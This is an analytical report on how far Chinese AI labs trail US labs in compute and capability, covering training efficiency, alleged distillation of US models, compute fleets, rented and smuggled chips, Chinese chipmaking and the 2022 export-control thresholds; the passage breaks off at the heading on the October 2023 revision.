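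Other biases could make the lag look longer than it is. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models can get a low ECI score despite being very good in their own field. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models can have an advantage on tasks in Chinese, which a set of mainly English benchmarks would miss.

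## Why the capability lag is shorter than the compute lag

Leading Chinese models trail the US frontier by roughly one to two years in training compute, but usually by only four to eight months in measured ability. Much of the difference is because training methods keep improving, so a lab that reaches a given amount of compute a year late can get more out of it than the first lab did. The rest must come from something that helps Chinese labs more than American ones, most plausibly distillation from US models, though its contribution is hard to measure.

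### R1 and o1

DeepSeek-R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute, if Epoch AI's guess for o1 is right. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and R1 followed four months later.

General progress over those four months explains part of the saving. Research at Epoch AI in 2024 found that the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance was falling about threefold a year. At that rate, four months of progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3^(4/12), or about 1.4. Dividing ten by 1.4 leaves a factor of about seven that general progress does not explain. To explain the full tenfold difference, general progress would have had to make methods 1,000 times as efficient in a year.

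The factor of seven depends on the guess for o1, and it probably overstates DeepSeek's achievement, because R1 did not quite reach the US frontier. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from a US think tank, puts the gap at about three points in January 2025, as read from Epoch AI's capability chart. The gap was also unusually small then. By the same reading, it had been about 26 points in September 2023, and it widened again to about nine by November 2025.

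### What equal methods would give

The fitted trends are a better guide than one pair of models. In January 2025 they implied that leading US models used 8.4 times as much training compute as leading Chinese models. US training compute, growing 4.8-fold a year, had taken 16 months to increase by that factor. But US labs also improved their methods over those 16 months. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, the "effective compute" of US models (their training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grew 14.4-fold a year (4.8 × 3).

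Suppose Chinese labs always had methods exactly as good as the Americans'. They would then be behind by a factor of 8.4 in effective compute, just as in ordinary compute, but US labs cover that distance faster:

capability lag = ln(8.4) / ln(14.4) ≈ 0.8 years, or about 10 months

So using the same methods as US labs would be enough to shorten Chinese labs' capability lag from 16 months to 10, even if they were no more efficient than US labs. If they learned the methods US labs had used at a given level of compute only after reaching that level themselves, the capability lag would be the full 16 months.

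The result depends on how fast methods improve. Epoch AI considers reasoning a much larger efficiency gain than most other innovations, so the rate may have been higher than threefold in 2025 and 2026. The table shows both calculations at several rates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | R1's tenfold saving: explained by four months' progress | Left unexplained | Capability lag with equal methods, January 2025 |
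|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.3× | 7.9× | 11 months |
| 3× | 1.4× | 6.9× | 10 months |
| 5× | 1.7× | 5.8× | 8 months |
| 10× | 2.2× | 4.6× | 7 months |

If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, the average lag of seven months implies that Chinese labs got about 1.8 times as much from each operation as US labs did at the same date. A four-month lag would imply about 3.5 times as much. Both figures are smaller than the factor of seven for R1, partly because Epoch AI guesses that o1 used more compute than the trend for its date. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the average lag can be explained without any Chinese advantage.

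Chinese labs' efficiency advantage has probably had to grow since then. If the compute ratio had reached 18 by mid-2026, as Epoch AI's trends implied, Chinese labs would have been 13 months behind with equally efficient methods. To be only seven months behind, they would have needed to be almost four times as efficient as US labs.

A technique that helps both countries equally cannot explain why the capability lag is shorter than the compute lag, because the compute ratio would matter as much as before. In April 2026, Epoch AI therefore analyzed whether each possible source of efficiency helps labs with little compute more than labs with a lot.

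### Inventing better methods

Chinese labs could be better at inventing efficient methods. A lab short of chips has more to gain from saving compute. Chinese labs may also take more technical risks, since a failed experiment wastes less compute when training runs are smaller. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, as saying that Chinese labs cut the calculations needed for attention by a factor of ten. Attention is only part of the compute in a training run, so the saving on the whole run would be much smaller.

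Large labs have advantages of their own. They can run more experiments and test whether an idea still works at a larger scale. Some innovations also save more compute as training runs grow. Epoch AI gives the example of the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. US labs also pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a difference of about two to one after adjusting for the cost of living.

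Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and concludes that labs with more compute probably innovate faster. That history is some evidence for the conclusion, but coming up with those ideas may not have required much compute.

Publication further weakens the case for a lasting Chinese advantage. *America First*, by mtslive, says that US labs have made several techniques pioneered in China central to their own models. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish detailed reports, so an American competitor can adopt a good idea within months and apply it with far more compute. Chinese inventions could still give their developers a temporary lead in efficiency, which may be enough to account for a factor of 1.8.

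### Copying ideas

Ideas also spread between labs. Researchers talk to each other and change jobs, and a lab can often work out how a rival built a model from what the rival has made public. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough for others to do it too. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after Roger Bannister showed it was possible.

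A small team was able to reconstruct much of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, from a broad outline of its design. DeepMind presented that outline in late 2020, and within seven months academics had built a similar system called RoseTTAFold. The two groups published their papers on the same day. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and by Epoch AI's estimates it took about half the compute (1.4 × 10²¹ operations against 3 × 10²¹). Similarly, several labs had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and some had used several times less compute than OpenAI.

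Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't let them skip this work. US labs can copy too, most easily from open Chinese models. Economists have found that when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rises by 2–3%. Epoch AI admits that this finding isn't directly comparable, but the finding does not suggest an effect large enough to offset a tenfold gap.

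For those reasons, copying probably won't bring Chinese labs level with US ones, but it can still shorten the capability lag. If it keeps Chinese methods about as good as American ones, it explains the fall from 16 months to 10 in the calculation above, which is most of the difference between the two lags. Copying alone can't explain the remaining three months, because it can't make Chinese labs more efficient than US labs.

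### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation helps trailing labs more than the leader, because a lab gains most from training on the outputs of a model better than its own. US labs distil their own large models into smaller ones, but the lab with the strongest model has no better model to distil from.

In the original distillation technique, the student model learns from the probabilities that the teacher model assigns to every possible next token. A lab that distils a rival's closed model usually has only the text of its answers, but that text can be enough. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly four billion tokens, to distil R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series and Meta's Llama series. A leading Chinese model is pre-trained on several thousand times as many tokens.

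Epoch AI estimates that the distilled Qwen models needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models to reach the same score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they needed hundreds or thousands of times less. This gap suggests that distillation transfers some skills much better than others.

The next table gives Epoch AI's figures for the distilled models, with a rough estimate of the compute behind each. The estimates assume Alibaba trained every model size on as many tokens as its 72-billion-parameter model. AIME is another mathematics competition.

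| Model | Active parameters | Approximate compute (FLOP) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 0.2 × 10²⁴ | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

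Distillation reduced compute only modestly relative to R1, the teacher model. The 14B model used about 40% of R1's compute and scored 10 to 12 points lower on AIME and GPQA. The 7B model used a fifth of R1's compute and nearly matched it on MATH, but scored more than 20 points lower on both AIME and GPQA.

Evidence from broader sets of benchmarks also suggests that distillation reduces the compute needed by several times. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used several other techniques as well, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, judging by their speed. People who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller model does considerably worse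 on some benchmarks. Both examples are indirect evidence about compute, since the first is a saving in tokens and the second in parameters.

Epoch AI's "weak" guess is that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but does not close it. Epoch AI also notes that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use. A model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason across many kinds of task, so a lab that distils still has to build the training tasks and pay for the compute.

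Even a threefold saving from distillation would more than cover the 1.8-fold gap implied by the average lag in early 2025. It would cover most of the fourfold gap for mid-2026, but less than half of the sevenfold gap for R1. Distillation could therefore explain most of the gap that remains if Chinese and US labs have equally efficient methods. Whether it does depends on how much Chinese labs have distilled from US models.

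### The allegations and the replies

Distillation is a standard technique and isn't illegal, but there is a dispute over permission. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic forbids training competing systems on its output without its consent. Anthropic also doesn't offer Claude in China.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. That same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' output. Anthropic later accused operators linked to Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges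 between 22 April and 5 June.

The US government made the same accusation in April, when White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In July, the administration accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model by distillation, while defending open-weight models in general (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

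The broadest accusation came on 8 September 2026, when the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as saying that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to scientific self-reliance.

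Outsiders can check little of this because the US companies hold the logs and account records. SCSP, which is sympathetic to the accusations, says the counts come from the companies and nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome because it competes with the accused labs and campaigns for tighter export controls.

Independent evidence shows that Chinese researchers have trained models on US output, though on a smaller scale. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026) draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a Qwen model. Alibaba's own researchers reported in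 April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

These papers contradict a flat denial that Chinese companies have distilled US models, but they do not show that the companies used tens of millions of exchanges from fraudulent accounts. Chinese officials have taken a softer line in private than in public. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a normal technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment.

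### How much the alleged distillation could explain

The number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much a model learned, but it helps show whether a lab could have collected enough data to matter. For MiniMax, Epoch AI assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure that AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggested. The next table applies the same assumption to SCSP's minimum count for each company.

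| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Tokens, at 10,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |

DeepSeek used about four billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models, so Alibaba, MiniMax and Moonshot would each have had more than enough for a similar project. Lambert thinks an amount like MiniMax's could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. The true totals may be lower, since the US agencies describe billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which suggests the exchanges were shorter than these estimates assume. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot's total would fall to 3.4 billion.

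DeepSeek is harder to fit into this explanation. Its alleged use of Claude was about 1% of MiniMax's, yet CAISI found DeepSeek-V4-Pro about as capable as GPT-5. But the 1% figure covers only Claude use through accounts that Anthropic detected, and OpenAI has separately made a similar accusation against DeepSeek. Researchers have also compared the words and phrases that different models overuse, and the patterns might mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's output to training on Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight such evidence deserves.

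Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in July that the US lead averaged six to nine months and could have been 12 to 18 months if Chinese firms had not distilled US models (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). By his estimate, distillation halves the lag. With effective compute growing 14.4-fold a year, saving six months is equivalent to a 3.8-fold increase in effective compute, and saving nine months to a 7.4-fold increase. The first figure is consistent with Epoch AI's guess of "several times", but the second exceeds the upper limit that Epoch AI derives from Olmo 3.

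Chhabra gave no method for the estimate, and it comes from a company with a stake in the dispute. It is still plausible. If Chinese and US labs had equally good methods, a compute ratio of 18 would give a lag of 13 months in mid-2026, which falls within Chhabra's range for a world without distillation. But that calculation only shows that Chinese labs had some advantage, which could have come from better engineering rather than distillation.

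A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP accepts that benchmark scores cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of the other factors. A better test would be how the lag changes when distillation becomes harder.

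Such a test may have begun. Chhabra says that Anthropic now closes millions of accounts a week that help with distillation. In December, *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, argued that the US was pulling ahead again and that US companies' efforts to limit the spread of their models' abilities would force Chinese labs to rely more on their own compute, data and methods. As evidence, it cited the Artificial Analysis index, where no Chinese model was in the top ten. Kimi K3.1 Pro was twelfth, 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. However, Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in late October, and a Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old ones, so the new tests may explain much of the apparent change.

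### If US labs slowed down

In September 2026, the heads of several US labs called for slower development of frontier AI. A common objection is that China is only months behind and would soon overtake the US. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the present lag is a poor guide to what would happen if US labs slowed down, because it reflects conditions in which US labs are moving at full speed and Chinese labs are learning from them.

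They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, training tasks bought from US suppliers, espionage, returning researchers and the use of US models in research. If US progress slowed, the US-derived part would grow more slowly too. They single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and is relatively easy to restrict.

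If US models stopped improving, how soon Chinese labs caught up would depend on whether they could keep improving their methods without new US models to learn from. As a rough calculation, suppose they were seven months behind when US progress stopped. At the earlier rate of 14.4-fold a year, seven months corresponds to a factor of 4.7 in effective compute. Chinese training compute grows about 2.9-fold a year. If Chinese methods also kept improving threefold a year, the labs would catch up in about nine months. If their methods stopped improving, catching up would take nearly 18 months. Restricting their access to US chips would lengthen both times.

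Distillation also weakens the case for a slowdown in one respect, because Chinese labs could keep distilling the US models already on sale until they had nearly caught up. But a student model gains less from distillation as it approaches its teacher's capability, and Epoch AI regards distillation and copying mainly as ways to catch up. Chinese labs would need better methods of their own or more compute to overtake the US frontier.

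In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) calls the US lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it by distilling US models or stealing their weights, and argues that the durable American advantage is in total compute. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal ability. On that estimate, US labs could give up some of their lead to work on safety and security and still keep pace with China afterwards.

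That argument depends on the compute advantage lasting through the slowdown. It also depends on extra time helping labs to prevent theft, but Parrack says US labs are not on course to secure their models against a determined state. If Chinese intelligence services stole a frontier model's weights during a slowdown, Chinese labs could run the model at once, without the months of training that distillation requires.

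## How much computing power the labs have in total

A lab's final training run uses only a small part of its computing power. The rest goes to running experiments, generating training data, training models that are never released, and serving customers. At the end of 2026, the five leading US developers have about ten times as much computing power on average as the five leading Chinese ones. The gap is much smaller for ByteDance and much larger for DeepSeek.

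### How much goes into final runs

Few labs publish what they spend on compute. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared these figures with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
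| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending totals for the two Chinese companies come from their listing documents, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They converted each model's training compute into chip-hours and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. For example, GLM-4.5 took an estimated 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about 4.9 million H800 hours at 25% utilisation, or roughly $10 million at $2 an hour. Because labs pay for compute months before a model comes out, Denain and Wu matched each period's spending with the models released one quarter later.

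The shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but that is too low because its research total still includes video work. Z.ai's total covers only payments to outside providers, so its true share for final runs could be lower than 12.3% if it also did research on its own hardware.

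These are also shares of spending, not of computing operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix them. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

Even so, all three companies spent several times as much on other research as on final runs, and none of these totals includes the cost of serving customers. Two labs with equally large final runs could therefore have very different resources.

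### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known cost figure for a Chinese model is the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave for V3 in its technical report. DeepSeek multiplied the run's 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training accounts for $5.33 million of the total. At the prices Denain and Wu consider plausible, the same hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

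The figure is a reasonable estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for the final run. It excludes earlier research and experiments, salaries, the later reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, and the cost of running the models for users.

The reported cost of training V3 also excludes the price of buying the hardware. Blablová and Rahman give the original retail price of an H100 as $44,000. If H800s cost about the same, the 2,048 chips in DeepSeek's cluster would have cost around $90 million. DeepSeek could use the chips for many other projects, so not all of that cost belongs to V3, but a lab can't do a run like this without buying or renting such a cluster.

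DeepSeek has not published its total spending on research compute. If final training runs took the same share of that spending as at the other three companies, the $5.6 million for V3's final run would correspond to a total of $25–58 million. This range is only illustrative because the shares cover all the models a company released in a period, and V3 is a single model.

The $5.6 million covers only the final training run of DeepSeek's V3, but it is often compared with the billions that US labs spend across the whole company. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost about 900 times as much as V3's final run. OpenAI's own final runs cost about $500 million, or 90 times as much, for several models.

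### The labs' fleets at the end of 2026

*How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, a December 2026 report by Pilz and Khan for the Institute for Progress (IFP), estimates how much compute the leading developers have at the end of the year. It gives the totals in B300 equivalents, each worth about two and a half H100s.

| Developer | B300 equivalents | US average divided by this figure |
|---|---|---|
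| Top five US developers, average | 1,370,000 | 1 |
| ByteDance Seed | 350,000 | 4 |
| Top five Chinese developers, average | 130,000 | 10 |
| DeepSeek | 35,000 | 39 |

The 80% interval for the ratio of the two averages is 6 to 18, so the US developers have a large lead even at the lower end.

Chinese companies differ widely in how much compute they have. ByteDance has more than half of the top five's combined 650,000 B300 equivalents, and the other four average only 75,000 each. The average US developer has about twice as much compute as all five together. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

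Pilz and Khan argue for tighter export controls, so they have a stake in how people see the US lead. Other writers give similar figures for the two countries as a whole. Parrack puts the American advantage at nine to one, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven to one. This agreement adds only a little support, because the estimates may draw on some of the same data.

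DeepSeek's total shows that the size of a final training run is a poor guide to a lab's resources. A B300 can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. At 15–30% utilisation, 35,000 of them could perform the 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training in two to four days. In three to six weeks they could perform 10²⁶ operations, more than any known Chinese run has used.

In practice DeepSeek couldn't use its whole fleet this way, because the chips would have to be connected in one cluster and the company would have to stop running experiments and serving customers. It already seems to be short of compute for its customers. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes reports from November that DeepSeek had set daily limits for non-paying users and was cutting off long conversations, which take more compute.

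The gap between the two countries' largest training runs looks wider than the gap between their fleets. Mythos 5 may have taken 50 to 100 times as much training compute as Kimi K3, while leading US developers' fleets are ten times as large as those of their Chinese counterparts. The estimate for Mythos 5 may be too high. The difference may also arise because K3 came from a start-up, Moonshot. If Moonshot's fleet is closer in size to DeepSeek's than to ByteDance's, the average US developer has several tens of times as much compute as Moonshot.

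### How the definition changes the ratio

Pilz and Khan also calculated the ratio in other ways.

| What is compared | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|
| All AI chips, by the country where they are | 11 |
| All AI chips, by the home country of the user | 8.1 |
| Top five developers, by 8-bit operations | 10 |
| Top five developers, by memory bandwidth | 6.2 |

The first two rows differ mainly because Chinese companies rent chips abroad. A chip in Malaysia that ByteDance rents counts towards China's total by user but not by location. Counting by user is the better guide to what Chinese labs can train, while counting by location is more relevant to what they would have left if they lost access to foreign data centres.

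Counting computing power by owner would give a third total that is misleading for individual labs. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own TPUs have the capacity of almost four million H100s, or about 1.6 million B300s, but Google rents some of that capacity to other developers, including Anthropic.

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processor. It often limits how fast a model can generate text, because the chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory repeatedly as it produces new tokens. That makes bandwidth especially important for serving customers and for reinforcement learning, in which models generate large amounts of text.

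The US lead is smaller on this measure because Chinese labs have more chips that are weak in arithmetic but relatively strong in memory, such as the H20, which Nvidia designed for China. The next table shows the same pattern in Huawei's chips and an older Nvidia chip, using specifications that Blablová and Rahman collected.

| Chip | 16-bit speed, as a share of a B300's | Memory bandwidth, as a share of a B300's |
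|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 12% | 19% |
| Nvidia H100 | 40% | 41% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 15% | 20% |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 30% | 40% |

The ratio of ten is more informative for pre-training, because arithmetic is usually the main limit there. The ratio of 6.2 may be closer to the real difference for running a finished model.

### Chips rented abroad

The two national ratios give a rough idea of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. If the US total were the same under both definitions, the drop in the ratio from 11 to 8.1 would mean that chips abroad add about 36% to the compute inside China and make up about 26% of all the compute Chinese companies use. The US total probably isn't exactly the same, since American companies use chips abroad and foreign companies use chips in the United States.

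The Wall Street Journal reported a similar figure in November, saying that Chinese companies legally got as much as a quarter of their computing power from Nvidia chips in other countries, most notably Malaysia, according to Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026). The amount could be larger. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could add more than 60% to China's compute, which would make rented chips almost two-fifths of the total.

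Individual contracts can be large by Chinese standards. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Those chips have about as much computing power as 13,500 B300s, or nearly two-fifths of DeepSeek's total. According to SemiAnalysis, ByteDance is Oracle's largest customer, which helps explain why it has so much more compute than other Chinese developers.

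For years the US government did little to restrict this rental market. The Carnegie Endowment suggests it may have had strategic reasons. Rental let Washington see what Chinese technology companies were doing, kept them as customers of American firms, and left the US the option of restricting access later.

The restriction came with the November 2026 rule. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies and makes those data centres identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026). Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying buyers headquartered in the US, according to Morrison Foerster.

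The rule's effect depends largely on what happens to capacity that Chinese companies already rent. The Carnegie Endowment found that many customers had reserved capacity in South-East Asia for five to seven years. The Wall Street Journal expects the rule to cut off Chinese access to this hardware and says American companies could get some of it. If Chinese companies lost all their rented chips and found no replacements, the ratio by user would rise from 8.1 to about 11.

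### How uncertain China's total is

Estimates of the chips inside China are uncertain too, largely because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. At the median, about a third of China's compute was smuggled.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents from legal imports and domestic production. Smuggled chips bring the total to between 1.5 million and 2.8 million, depending on how many were smuggled.

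ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, or 1.1 million B300 equivalents. One author added up the supply of chips, another estimated how many chips China would need for its AI activity, and they reached the same figure without sharing their numbers until both had finished. The second author admits that the demand estimate involved much more guesswork and that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The supply estimate is also highly uncertain, and ChinaTalk uses it to argue that the US government should monitor cloud providers more closely.

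### China's own chips

Chinese manufacturers can't yet replace the foreign chips. In 2024, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Blablová and Rahman. In 16-bit performance, Huawei's output that year was equivalent to about 30,000 B300s, slightly less computing power than DeepSeek has now. Huawei reportedly aimed to make a combined 400,000 910Bs and 910Cs in 2025. Even if all had been 910Cs, they would have been equivalent to only 120,000 B300s, less than a tenth of the average US developer's fleet at the end of 2026.

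Manufacturing is one limit. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's chips, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. In mid-2025 fewer than half of the chips it made with its 7-nanometre process reportedly worked, compared with about 90% at TSMC, so SMIC would have to process nearly twice as much silicon as TSMC to get the same number of working chips.

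Huawei also had help from abroad after the controls began. TSMC is estimated to have made more than two million 910B processors for companies secretly acting for Huawei. That is ten times the number of 910Bs Huawei reportedly produced in 2024, so Huawei's output may overstate what Chinese factories could have made on their own.

The other limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that AI chips need next to the processor. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in November 2026. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who had made it.

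The shortage has pushed up chip prices. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its Ascend 950DT in September, 20–50% more than two months earlier. Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, had raised the price of its next chip by 20–30%, and the smaller companies MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised prices by similar amounts.

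Huawei acknowledged at a September event that it could not meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). At the same event, it brought the training version of its Ascend 960 forward by nine months, which could narrow the quality gap between the best US and Chinese chips. CFR, which wants to keep the export controls, had earlier compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and predicted that the lead of the best US chips would grow from fivefold to 17-fold by 2027.

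Chinese chipmakers are nevertheless gaining market share. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the two companies are set to dominate the country's AI server market. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect domestic chips to take nearly all of it. But market share is a poor measure of supply, because Huawei would gain share without making more chips if Nvidia sold fewer in China.

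Chinese chips are also harder to use for training than their specifications suggest. Huawei's 910C is rated at 76% of an H100's 16-bit speed, but DeepSeek measured its actual performance at about 60%. Developers often complain that Huawei's software is unstable and poorly documented. In 2025 many Chinese teams therefore used Huawei's chips to run finished models and saved their Nvidia chips for large training runs.

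## Chinese training runs under the 2022 and 2023 export controls

Many of the Nvidia chips that Chinese teams were reserving for large training runs in 2025 had been legal to export when the teams bought them. The first US rules, issued in October 2022, allowed the export of chips that could train a model almost as well as the banned ones. The United States restricted those chips a year later, but Chinese labs kept using the ones they had already bought. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and released it in December 2024, 13 months after Nvidia had to stop selling H800s to China.

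### The two tests of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted a chip only if it met two thresholds at once. The first was a score for processing performance:

score = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

A chip's score was its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operated on. The threshold was 4,800, which a chip could reach with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip's score differed between precisions, the highest one counted. The rule used the maker's advertised maximum speed, excluding the gain that some chips get from skipping zeros.

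Nvidia's A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its score is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, only 4% above the threshold.

The second threshold was a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second between a chip and other chips, excluding memory and counting both directions. The A100's link runs at that speed. Link speed matters in training because a large model is spread over many chips, which must keep passing intermediate results to each other.

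From 21 October 2022, exporters needed a licence to send China any chip that met both thresholds, and BIS's default was to refuse applications. BIS said that China was using such chips to modernise its armed forces, design weapons and run surveillance systems.

### How the A800 and H800 passed

Since a chip had to meet both thresholds to be restricted, Nvidia could comply by slowing the link alone. It began selling the A800 in November 2022, within weeks of the rule. According to Lenovo Press, the A800 differs from the A100 only in its link, which runs at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. Its performance score was still 4,992.

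Nvidia then did the same with the much faster H100, creating the H800 for export to China. The H800 kept the H100's full speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 15,824, more than three times the threshold. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*, Nvidia cut the link speed by about half and confirmed that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the chip.

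Slower links between chips lengthen a training run less than slower processors do. If the chips spend 90% of their time on arithmetic and 10% waiting for data from each other, halving the speed of the links makes the run 10% longer, while halving the speed of arithmetic makes it 90% longer. The actual delay depends on the model and on the software, which engineers can adapt to slow links.

### The revision of October 2023

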